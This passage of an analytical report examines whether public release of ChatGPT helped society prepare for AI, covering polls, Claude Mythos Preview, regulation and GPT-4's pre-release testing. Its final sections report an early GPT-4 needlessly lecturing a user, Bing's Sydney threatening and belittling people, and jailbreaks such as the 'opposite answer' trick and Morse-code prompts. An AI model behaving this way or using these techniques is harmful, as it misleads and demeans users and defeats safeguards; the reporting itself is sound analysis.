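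| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

ChatGPT had been public for almost two weeks when the December 2022 survey began, and it already had more than a million users. Concern was still roughly the same as a year earlier, although Pew had worded the 2021 question differently. It rose 14 points within the next eight months and has hardly changed since.

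The question is about AI in general, so it can miss changes in people's views on particular effects. Between August 2024 and June 2026, for instance, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 to 71 per cent.

### Use or reporting

Most Americans became worried about AI, or stayed calm about it, without the personal experience of using it that OpenAI thought they needed. A separate Pew survey in March 2023 found that 58 per cent of US adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 14 per cent had tried it.

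Those early users could account for the whole 14-point rise in concern only if every one of them went from untroubled before trying ChatGPT to more concerned than excited by August. More people tried it over the summer, which lowers the required share a little, but early users of a new technology are not usually the people most frightened by it. Later surveys also suggest that use did not drive concern. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on 5,119 adults questioned that February, found that about half of Americans used AI chatbots and roughly a quarter used them every day. Yet concern in June 2026 was exactly the same as in August 2023. If using chatbots made people worry, such a large increase in use should have raised concern at some point in the series.

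News reports and conversation therefore probably did more to start the debate than people's own use of the models. That weakens the defenders' claim about individuals, but they can still argue that society needed a small number of people to use ChatGPT where others could see the results. Teachers found its essays in students' homework, and programmers posted its answers online. Reporters could test it on anything they liked, without relying on a demonstration the company had prepared.

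A few hundred selected journalists and teachers could have done only part of this. They could have described what the model did, but not reported that 100 million people were using it, and the speed of adoption was a large part of the story. Politicians can also put off thinking about a laboratory prototype more easily than about something their constituents' children already use.

### What else happened in the same months

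ChatGPT launched only once, and there is no comparable world without it to check against. Other products also arrived while attention was rising. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney opened to test users in the summer of 2022, and Ryazanov and colleagues think coverage of AI-made pictures was already growing before ChatGPT. Outsiders could use these tools, so they don't support the argument that description would have been enough, but they suggest that some public argument about generative AI was coming even without ChatGPT.

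*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) found that headlines about ChatGPT and AI increased from December 2022 to March 2023, and linked the increase partly to Microsoft's new Bing in February and GPT-4 in March. Coverage of technology companies in the articles gathered by Xian and colleagues peaked in the two weeks after Google announced Bard and Microsoft launched Bing. Bard's announcement added to the excitement even though the public could not use it yet, but Google would hardly have announced it that week without ChatGPT to respond to.

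Pew's surveys cannot separate the effects of these events, because all of them happened between the December and August waves. The surveys show only that concern had not risen in the first two weeks of public chatbots but did rise during the first eight months.

China is the closest thing to a control group, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, but Chinese companies still reacted. According to a *South China Morning Post* headline in the collection that Xian and colleagues studied, Alibaba was testing a rival while China's technology firms raced to build the country's best chatbot. Many Chinese users reached ChatGPT indirectly, so the comparison is imperfect, but people there evidently did not need official access to take the technology seriously once it was public elsewhere.

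### GPT-3 and the limits of access

Comparing models that differed in both access and publicity is another way to test the claim.

| Model | Who could use it | How most outsiders heard of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, from June 2020 | Approved developers, later almost any developer | Articles and products built on it | Argument mainly among specialists |
| LaMDA, June 2022 | Google's own staff | An engineer's claim that it was sentient | World news, mostly about sentience |
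| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone, free | Friends, social media and the press | A broad and lasting debate |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organisations | Anthropic's announcement | Wide coverage and government action within days |

The press noticed GPT-3, and in September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion piece that its editors had assembled from eight of the model's drafts. But no broad public argument followed. Pew's first two surveys span the year in which OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers without a waiting list, and concern rose by one point between them. In the last six months of that period, the 18 news sites published 132 articles a month about AI of every kind.

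The best evidence for the defenders is that by 2022 GPT-3 had reached far more people than any trial in schools or hospitals would have, and it had not started the debate. A critic can fairly reply that OpenAI was selling GPT-3 to developers and was not trying to warn anyone. The example therefore leaves open whether a trial designed to start the debate would have done so.

Most people also had no direct experience of GPT-3, even when access was available. If they encountered it at all, it was inside another company's product, and OpenAI's limits on open-ended chatbots kept them from finding out how much the model could do.

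### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

LaMDA, by contrast, received a great deal of publicity although the public had almost no access to it. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began talking to the model in the autumn of 2021 to check whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own. The *Washington Post* reported his claim in June 2022. Google had already put him on paid leave, and it dismissed him in July. The company said its reviewers had found no evidence for his claim, and most researchers who commented agreed.

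News organisations around the world covered the story, so a closed language model could attract attention before ChatGPT. Lemoine published a transcript that he had compiled from several sessions, editing his questions for readability, but readers could not ask LaMDA anything themselves. They could not test whether it would claim just as readily to be a paper aeroplane, as it had in a Google demonstration a year earlier, or whether it could write a school essay. The debate was mostly about whether a machine could be conscious and whether Lemoine had fooled himself, and hardly anyone was rethinking coursework that June.

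The LaMDA episode also did not visibly change the measures of attention. It happened during the six months before ChatGPT that Ryazanov and colleagues used as their quiet period, so their figure of 132 articles a month already includes coverage of it. It also fell between Pew's surveys of November 2021 and December 2022. A sensational claim about a closed model drew a few weeks of news coverage. It may still have helped the debate later, since people who had read about LaMDA in June had some idea of what a chatbot was when they heard about ChatGPT in December, but nobody measured that.

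### What was different about ChatGPT

ChatGPT was a more polished version of technology that OpenAI was already selling, so a sudden advance in capability cannot explain the public response. The polish brought the technology to the attention of people who had never used GPT-3.

Anyone could try Character.AI's free chatbot from September 2022, but free access wasn't enough to start a worldwide argument in the ten weeks or so before ChatGPT appeared. Character.AI specialised in conversations with invented characters, which are easy to treat as entertainment. ChatGPT wrote essays, letters and computer code, so a user could see within minutes which parts of a job or a school course it might affect.

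This suggests that the response to ChatGPT depended on more than public access. ChatGPT was easy to reach, did a wide range of ordinary work, and produced results that users could show one another. If any of these had been missing, the response might have been much smaller. But this explanation rests on four or five cases whose outcomes were already known, and a different explanation could have been made to fit them. OpenAI's reputation and luck may also have mattered. The company's own employees did not foresee the response, which is a reason to be cautious about any explanation made afterwards.

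### The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview

According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called the heads of the largest US banks to an extraordinary meeting in April 2026 and warned them about Claude Mythos Preview. CNBC was reporting on the meeting by 10 April, three days after Anthropic's announcement. The White House meeting on AI with technology executives, which Xian and colleagues connect with a surge in coverage, took place on 4 May 2023, 155 days after ChatGPT's launch. The difference is striking, even though a warning about an immediate threat to banks is easier to arrange than a discussion of responsible innovation.

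Other governments and international bodies reacted as well.

- Canada's banking regulator emailed bank technology chiefs in April and named the model, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, reports. It warned that advanced AI could leave banks less time to find and fix weaknesses, according to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).
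- Finance ministers and central bankers discussed the model at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Washington, and the British government warned businesses that AI's offensive abilities were improving faster than it had estimated, according to Philenews' *AI Mythos*.
- Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses the model had found, The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws* reports. The White House asked the company not to give the model to more organisations for the time being.

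Politicians spoke about it publicly too. The News International's *Global banking crisis ahead?* quotes Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, saying the matter deserved every finance minister's attention. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company but said that if the technology "falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad".

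Most of these officials had not used the model they were reacting to. In the clearest case, the Federal Reserve warned the banks and then went without access for at least three more months. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the public needed early access because people must try a technology before they take it seriously.

Officials did, however, have more evidence than the company's announcement, and much more than Lemoine's readers had in 2022. Some banks and software companies had the model and could confirm what it did. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had also evaluated it independently. Philenews reports that the institute confirmed the model could exploit poorly protected systems and found a clear advance over earlier models, especially in attacks with many steps, though it was not dramatically better in every category.

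Outsiders had more trouble judging the size of the threat. Some experts quoted by Philenews pointed out that the industry as a whole had not yet tested the model in real conditions, and thought that part of the discussion came from the publicity any new frontier model gets. A regulator without access can pass on a warning but cannot check whether its own systems are at risk.

The public also could not see some of the government response. Canadians learned about their regulator's email in July, when the authorities released it under access-to-information rules. The general public may not have become more worried. Pew's measure of concern was 52 per cent in June 2026 and 50 per cent a year earlier, a difference small enough to be chance. A limited release got the attention of central bankers very quickly, but these surveys show no sign that it changed what most Americans thought about AI.

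Preparing for cyberattacks may not require public access. Banks can repair their software without a public debate, and most people will never need an opinion about a particular flaw in an operating system. Schools and employers are in a different position, because the effects of a chatbot depend on what millions of pupils and workers decide to do with it.

### Whether 2026 was possible only because of 2022

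Defenders of early access have a good reply to the Mythos case. By April 2026, officials and journalists had had access to public chatbots for more than three years, and half of American adults used them. A central banker who had watched ChatGPT grow from an awkward novelty into an everyday tool had less reason to dismiss a company's claim about its next model. Newspapers had reporters who specialised in AI. Stanford HAI dates the first AI safety institutes, including Britain's, to November 2023, so the British institute that checked Anthropic's claims did not exist when ChatGPT came out.

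The obvious pre-2022 announcement to test this reply against is OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 in February 2019. It made news, but nobody summoned the heads of America's banks. The contrast fits the idea that familiarity with chatbots made officials more willing to act on a description of a model.

The difference in the models' capabilities could explain it just as well. GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, while Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic, found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Software companies could check and fix those flaws, and bank regulators already knew how to treat a warning about faulty software. A model with the same abilities might have alarmed them in 2019 too. No such model existed then, so the effect of public familiarity cannot be separated from the effect of capability.

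Familiarity with chatbots probably did help, at least by making officials respond faster. But people had to become familiar with them only once. If people began to take language models seriously because of ChatGPT, that is a reason for its release in November 2022, but a weaker reason for each successive release. When Altman asked people in September 2026 to take OpenAI's word about its coming models, he was more likely to succeed than he would have been four years earlier, because by then most of his audience had used a language model.

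## What the debate achieved

Defenders of early release say ChatGPT gave society extra years to prepare, so the value of early release depends partly on how people used those years. By the end of November 2026, people had had four years to prepare.

Timing alone is weak evidence that the debate caused a policy. Some officials were working on AI before ChatGPT came out, and others used powers they already had.

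| Date | Outcome | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause | No |
| 31 March to 28 April 2023 | Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT | Yes, in Italy |
| 16 May 2023 | US Senate hearing with Altman | No |
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order on AI, revoked in January 2025 | No, but developers had to report tests |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit and first safety institutes | No |
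| December 2023 | Agreement on EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, in the EU, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| September 2025 | California's law on frontier models | No, but developers must publish safety plans |
| September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies | No, it is voluntary |

### The spring of 2023

Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the best-known demand of that spring. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but no leading developer paused.

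The signatories objected to building the next model but did not ask OpenAI to take ChatGPT down. They wanted a pause to "give society a chance to adapt", which is what OpenAI says iterative deployment is for. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need independent review and limits on computing power, and said that point had arrived.

Most of the works cited in the letter were older than ChatGPT. People had been making these arguments for years, and the new chatbots brought those arguments a much larger audience. The letter is good evidence that releasing the chatbots spread the debate, but it changed little at the companies it addressed.

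Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks. It objected that a fault had exposed some users' data, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and that the company did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service after adding privacy notices, a way to opt out and an age check. The authority relied on a European law that had applied since 2018, so it did not need a public debate to act. Its complaints about exposed user data and age checks depended on ChatGPT being public. Its complaint about training data would also have applied to an unreleased model, if the authority had known about it.

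The Senate hearing is the clearest example of what public access made possible. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it by playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. According to the official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), his Republican colleague Josh Hawley said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet reached the public's attention.

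Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and pay for the harm they cause. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, was less hopeful. He said the committee had just approved four bills on the abuse of children online after almost two decades of delay. He added that the Senate's purpose was to slow things down.

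PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. But public concern had brought technology executives to the White House and led federal agencies to promise to enforce existing consumer and civil rights laws against harmful AI products. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for legislation. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, Blumenthal said "there will be regulation" and that the only question was how soon and what kind. Three years later Congress still had not passed a general law on frontier models, although in 2025 it passed a narrower law against publishing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI.

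### Europe, Bletchley and the executive order

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's launch. The proposal classified AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, which left a gap in how it covered models with many uses. National governments were already trying to fill that gap in 2022. They adopted a joint position that covered general-purpose AI six days after ChatGPT's launch, too soon to have written it in response.

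ChatGPT probably made the EU's AI Act stricter on general-purpose models, though the Act would probably have included some rules for them anyway. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the models behind chatbots. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct, but mostly failed. Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and summarise its training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing used to train them, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

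The public debate helped bring about the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced it in June, after the open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models and after he had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, and when governments met again in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement.

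Britain's safety institute, announced at the summit, has lasted better, but it started with very little power. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that developers had released frontier models before any public body tested them, partly because the companies found it hard to deal with institutes in several countries. By April 2026 the British institute had independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. The institute is the best example of preparation the debate produced in 2023 that proved useful later.

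President Biden's executive order went further than the declaration by requiring developers training models above a certain scale to notify the government and share their red-teaming results. The debate may have helped Biden justify the order, but it did not prevent Donald Trump from revoking it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Public concern about AI had not fallen since Biden signed the order less than fifteen months earlier.

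### The states and the accord

With Congress inactive, state legislatures did much of the work of regulating the models. California's first bill would have forbidden developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. Legislators passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

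These state laws came out of a debate that ChatGPT had greatly intensified. In California, a majority of legislators supported a bill that would have let the state stop a dangerous release, but the bill that became law instead requires developers to explain themselves.

In August 2025 Illinois acted on a more specific problem by barring companies from offering AI systems as therapists, after people had begun telling chatbots about their troubles. Legislators could hardly have seen the need for this law while a few researchers were testing a model in a laboratory. Defenders of early access predicted this kind of result, though it took almost three years.

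By September 2026 the chief executives were making part of the pause letter's case. Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed. At the end of that month, the Associated Press reported, Trump and leading technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. The break-ins by AI agents that summer probably explain the accord better than the debate of 2023 does. The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a Dublin conference in October that new safety laws were urgently needed and that some in the industry had to get over their "allergy" to regulation.

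### Adapting to a model that already exists

Most of these measures are requirements or requests for developers. OpenAI argued more broadly that schools, employers and everyone else would adjust as well. Bernardi and colleagues define this societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, given what the capability is and how widely it has spread. Teaching staff to recognise a fraudulent email is adaptation, but installing a filter in a chatbot is not, because it changes what the chatbot can do.

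The paper divides the path from a model to its effects into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and further damage follows. Developers and regulators usually act on the first two steps, while society can adapt at the other three. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a language model to write personalized emails that trick a company's employees into giving up secret information.

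- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can keep its employees' contact details private, and the state can threaten punishment.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train staff, flag suspicious messages and let very few people open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. The company can keep false documents on its servers, so that a buyer does not know which ones to believe.

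The same division applies to schoolwork. A teacher can avoid the problem by setting essays in class, defend against it by questioning pupils about what they handed in, or teach the material again after finding that a pupil has learned nothing.

Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more over time because controlling the models will get harder. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each with more computing than GPT-3 used. A government that tried to control every model of a given ability would end up supervising ever smaller companies, and eventually individuals.

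To adapt, a society has to repeatedly identify risks, find responses, put them into practice and check whether they worked. The paper calls a society that can do this well resilient. It lists three obstacles to putting responses into practice: people may not share an understanding of the problem, institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. Public access helps mainly with the first. A head teacher who tries a free chatbot can see the problem it creates for homework, but the school still needs money to solve it.

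The paper also weakens the claim that society needs immediate public release to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, and they want developers and outside testers to share information before a model comes out. They also want educators and journalists to keep telling the public what advanced AI can do, but that recommendation doesn't settle how many people should have access to the model.

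### Schools and work

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the ban and said the schools had at first overlooked the technology's potential. That was quick for a large institution, and the same argument would probably not have happened if pupils had been unable to use the model.

Training teachers, the most basic step, took longer. RAND, an American research organisation, found that 23 per cent of US school districts had trained teachers on AI by the autumn of 2023 and 48 per cent a year later, two years after the launch. By then, 67 per cent of the richest districts had done so, compared with 39 per cent of the poorest. Pew found that the share of American teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled from 13 to 26 per cent over roughly the same period. The slow progress and the gap between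 rich and poor districts are what one would expect from the second obstacle on Bernardi's list.

Some workers adapted faster because they already had a union to bargain for them. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, partly over AI. Their agreement that September barred studios from treating a machine's output as a writer's work or from making writers use AI. ChatGPT probably strengthened their case, since any writer or producer could ask it for a scene. But the union's contract was due to expire that spring anyway, and few other workers had as much power to halt production.

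In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations likely to be affected by chatbots. Among workers whose employers encouraged use, 83 per cent had used the tools, compared with 47 per cent of other workers. The economists found almost no effect on pay or hours up to 2024. The figures show that people were learning to use chatbots, but they are little evidence of whether anyone had prepared for job losses.

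In 2023, Blumenthal called the loss of millions of jobs perhaps his "biggest nightmare" and spoke of the training and relocation that workers might need. In the summer of 2026, a group of prominent AI researchers and economists was still warning of sweeping consequences from large job losses, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. The debate raised this risk early, but it is much harder to point to a response that matches it in scale.

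### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, offers a different way to count preparation time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues against trying to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists forever. The first model with a given skill is very expensive, but copying that skill soon becomes cheap. Within a couple of years, a skill that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming computer.

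The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* supports Toner's comparison with nuclear weapons. Stopping their spread has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium required kept falling until ordinary soil contained enough, so that inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

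She calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an adaptation buffer. It opens when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, at date *F*, and closes when almost anyone can get it, at date *W*:

adaptation buffer = *W* − *F*

Better forecasting lets defenders start preparing earlier, and a limited delay in spreading the capability gives them longer to prepare. They can use that time to secure power stations, stockpile protective equipment or expand disease monitoring.

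The preparation time discussed earlier starts when society takes a capability seriously, while Toner's buffer starts when experts can foresee it. If officials ignore the experts until a model is public, they waste part of the buffer. ChatGPT may have reduced that waste for later models by making officials more willing to listen. But giving the public full use of a dangerous capability would end the buffer for it, so early access can help society prepare for chatbots but leave it less time to prepare for cyberattacks.

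Claude Mythos Preview is a rough example. If rivals match it as soon as Anthropic expected, and their models are easy to obtain and lack good safeguards, defenders will have had a buffer of eight to fourteen months from its announcement. Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* reports that Hassabis wants defenders to use new systems to repair software, "maybe before they're generally released", which would be a deliberate use of that buffer.

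Toner does not promise that adaptation will work, since several dangers might arrive at once or the repairs might be too slow. She also limits the argument to people misusing AI. She is less confident that adaptation would help with an AI that escapes human control, because societies have a lot of experience with people misusing powerful technology but none with machines smarter than humans.

### Hassabis on an unprepared public

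In October 2026 Demis Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that he now expected AGI within two to three years. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that he thought the public was not at all prepared for how AGI might affect social values, the distribution of wealth and the way people live.

If he is right, four years of public chatbots did not do what the defenders hoped. But he was talking about AGI, and a society can be ready for chatbots without being ready for AGI. He also has reasons to sound urgent. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he has acknowledged that he chose some of his language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That he still saw a need to do this suggests that using chatbots had not been enough to persuade them.

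Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* describes AI tools as deeply unpopular in America and reports that Hassabis hopes to change people's minds by using AI to cure cancer. This remedy is also odd, because although a cure would be a very good reason to like AI, it would not help accountants retrain or governments work out how to tax companies with hardly any employees.

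He is wary of legislation as well, saying in an interview that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Yet The Decoder reports that in July he had proposed a US standards body, paid for by the industry. Its tests would be voluntary at first and compulsory later, and it could even coordinate a slowdown. These positions are consistent if he objects mainly to fixed rules, since he told the Dublin conference that certification should change quickly as the technology does. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis's company, argues more urgently in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that the sooner governments regulate AI, the better.

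### What people say they want

Americans have mostly told pollsters that they want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. In 2023, YouGov polled voters about the pace of AI development on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. Pew asked about regulation in 2024. Gallup ran its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's technological position. The Future of Life Institute ran a poll later that year. The table paraphrases the answer options.

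| Poll | US sample | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down, or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 adults | Worry more that government will not regulate AI enough, or that it will go too far | 58% not enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% as fast as possible |
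| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Several policies on superhuman AI | 64% wait until it is proven safe, or never build it; 5% fast and unregulated |

Two of the sponsors wanted roughly these answers, and the Gallup question makes rules more attractive by including data security, which almost everyone likes. But Schmidt's organisation had no obvious wish to find support for slowing down, and its result points the same way. More than 134,000 people have signed a 2025 statement, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". Signatories are not a random sample, so the number is better evidence of commitment than of how common the view is.

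None of these poll questions was about whether the public should get a new model early. Someone who wants slower development could still want ChatGPT open to everyone, so the polls are better evidence against a fast race than against public access.

### The consent objection

A debate that starts with a release comes too late to decide whether the release should happen. By the time people could argue about ChatGPT, OpenAI had released it without asking them. The pause letter objected that "unelected tech leaders" should not be making such decisions.

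Using ChatGPT was voluntary, which answers part of the objection, but a teacher who never opened the program still had to mark essays written with it. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) extend the point to international security. They argue that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations, and that decisions about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risk.

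Companies launch most products, including search engines, without asking the public first. If failing to consult the public is an objection to ChatGPT but not to every new website, the reason must be the size of ChatGPT's effects on other people and how hard they are to undo. In November 2022 those effects looked modest even to OpenAI. A company that keeps a model secret also does so without asking the public. But it can usually still release the model later or keep it secret, at least until a rival launches, while a company that has released a popular product can no longer choose secrecy.

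The best reply is that, although the debate came too late for ChatGPT, OpenAI gave people the chance to decide about later, stronger models by releasing a weak one. That works only if their decisions take effect before those models arrive. GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 1,341 days after.

The reply is stronger in 2026 than it would have been in any earlier year. The Commission can now order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in Europe. An elected parliament and national governments agreed on this power after long public argument. But the Commission does not license models in advance, so a developer can release a model first and deal with the regulator afterwards.

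In the United States, companies made most of the important decisions. Anthropic chose when to release Claude Fable 5, while OpenAI chose who would get GPT-6 Astra first and decided for itself to pause training that September. Companies can also leave the White House accord without breaking any law. The government did suspend access to Fable 5, but through an export control directive that the public had no part in writing. That did not make the directive illegitimate, because an elected government can act on voters' behalf without consulting them on each model. But the defenders of early access had promised that people who used the early models would help decide about the later ones, and voters had no more formal say over the release of Astra than over the release of ChatGPT.

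## What mass use taught about safety, and what it cost

OpenAI also released its models so that users would expose faults its own staff had missed. Hassabis agrees that developers need millions of testers to understand a system fully. Critics of early access reply that work before release makes a model safer without turning the public into test subjects. Each side may be right about different faults. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own accounts of what it caught and missed.

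### OpenAI's six months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test the model, many by trying to make it misbehave. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, education and healthcare. OpenAI retrained the model in response to their findings, then repeated the process. For example, when an expert got an early version to explain how to make a dangerous chemical at home, OpenAI collected more training examples of such requests, and the released version refused.

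To teach GPT-4 when to refuse, OpenAI used another copy of GPT-4 to classify its replies. The second copy matched each reply to a category on a written list, such as a plain refusal, an evasive refusal or an answer with harmful content. OpenAI then rewarded the model in training for refusing dangerous requests and for answering harmless ones. The reward for answering was needed because an early version had lectured a user who only asked where to buy cheap cigarettes.

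| What OpenAI measured | Result for the released GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Complying with requests that OpenAI's rules forbid | 82% less than GPT-3.5 |
| Following the rules on sensitive subjects, such as medical advice | 29% more often than GPT-3.5 |
| Writing toxic text when continuing snippets from the web | 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding false statements about the world | 19 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 |
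| Adding nothing to a document the user supplied | 29 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 |
| TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions | About 60% correct, against 30% for an earlier version |

Most of these figures compare GPT-4 with a weaker model, so they don't separate the effect of the safety work from that of a better underlying model. The TruthfulQA result is more informative because it shows that most of the improvement came from work OpenAI did between building the model and releasing it. Before the additional training, GPT-4 did only slightly better on those questions than GPT-3.5. However, OpenAI chose the tests and wrote the rules, and outsiders could not repeat its internal tests.

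People could still prompt the released model into breaking its rules, which users call jailbreaking. In an example OpenAI published, a user told GPT-4 to answer every question twice, once normally and once as its opposite. GPT-4 refused in its normal answer but wrote the racist list the user wanted in the opposite one. Developers could also write a hateful character into the hidden instructions that come before a conversation, and OpenAI called this one of the most effective attacks at the time.

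The experts also had blind spots. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that its way of recruiting them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. A software engineer, Shane Jones, later noticed that users could sometimes use Morse code to get pictures from GPT-4 that it refused to make when asked in English. OpenAI thanked him in a passage it must have added after GPT-4's launch in March 2023, since the image generator involved did not exist then.

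The six months were also not entirely private. ChatGPT opened to the public about halfway through, and to reduce false statements, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong and used them to train the program that scores GPT-4's replies. It also took most of the requests for its refusal training from real use of its products, with users' consent.

GPT-4 is therefore evidence for both sides, because the work before its release made it safer, but some of the material for that work came from the public release of a weaker model. OpenAI did not report how GPT-4 would have scored without that material. OpenAI could work on some faults without users. For example, to stop GPT-4 from adding information that wasn't in a document it was given, the company had the model list any made-up information in its answer and rewrite the answer, up to five times, until it found none. The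 company then trained the model on the first and last versions.

### Bing and the complaint from India

Some people used GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited set of users access to a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* describes the chatbot as using "the next generation of GPT". Microsoft confirmed in March that this was GPT-4.

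Microsoft's Sydney chatbot soon became notorious. HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply* recounts that it told a *New York Times* journalist he was not happily married and said it wanted to steal nuclear codes. Microsoft quickly limited each conversation to five exchanges and each user to fifty exchanges a day.

Bing is an imperfect example of GPT-4 without the safety work. OpenAI had already been working on the model for six months, and it is unclear how much of the resulting training went into Bing's version. Microsoft also added its own instructions and connected the model to search results. OpenAI's published tests mostly covered single requests for forbidden material, while Bing's worst replies came in long conversations, which is why Microsoft limited conversation length.

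A tester in India named Deepa Gupta had already complained about similar behaviour on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, when she posted replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum. Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that one reply called her "irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023) quotes another in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, in which the chatbot rejected her complaint with "I do not need or want your feedback".

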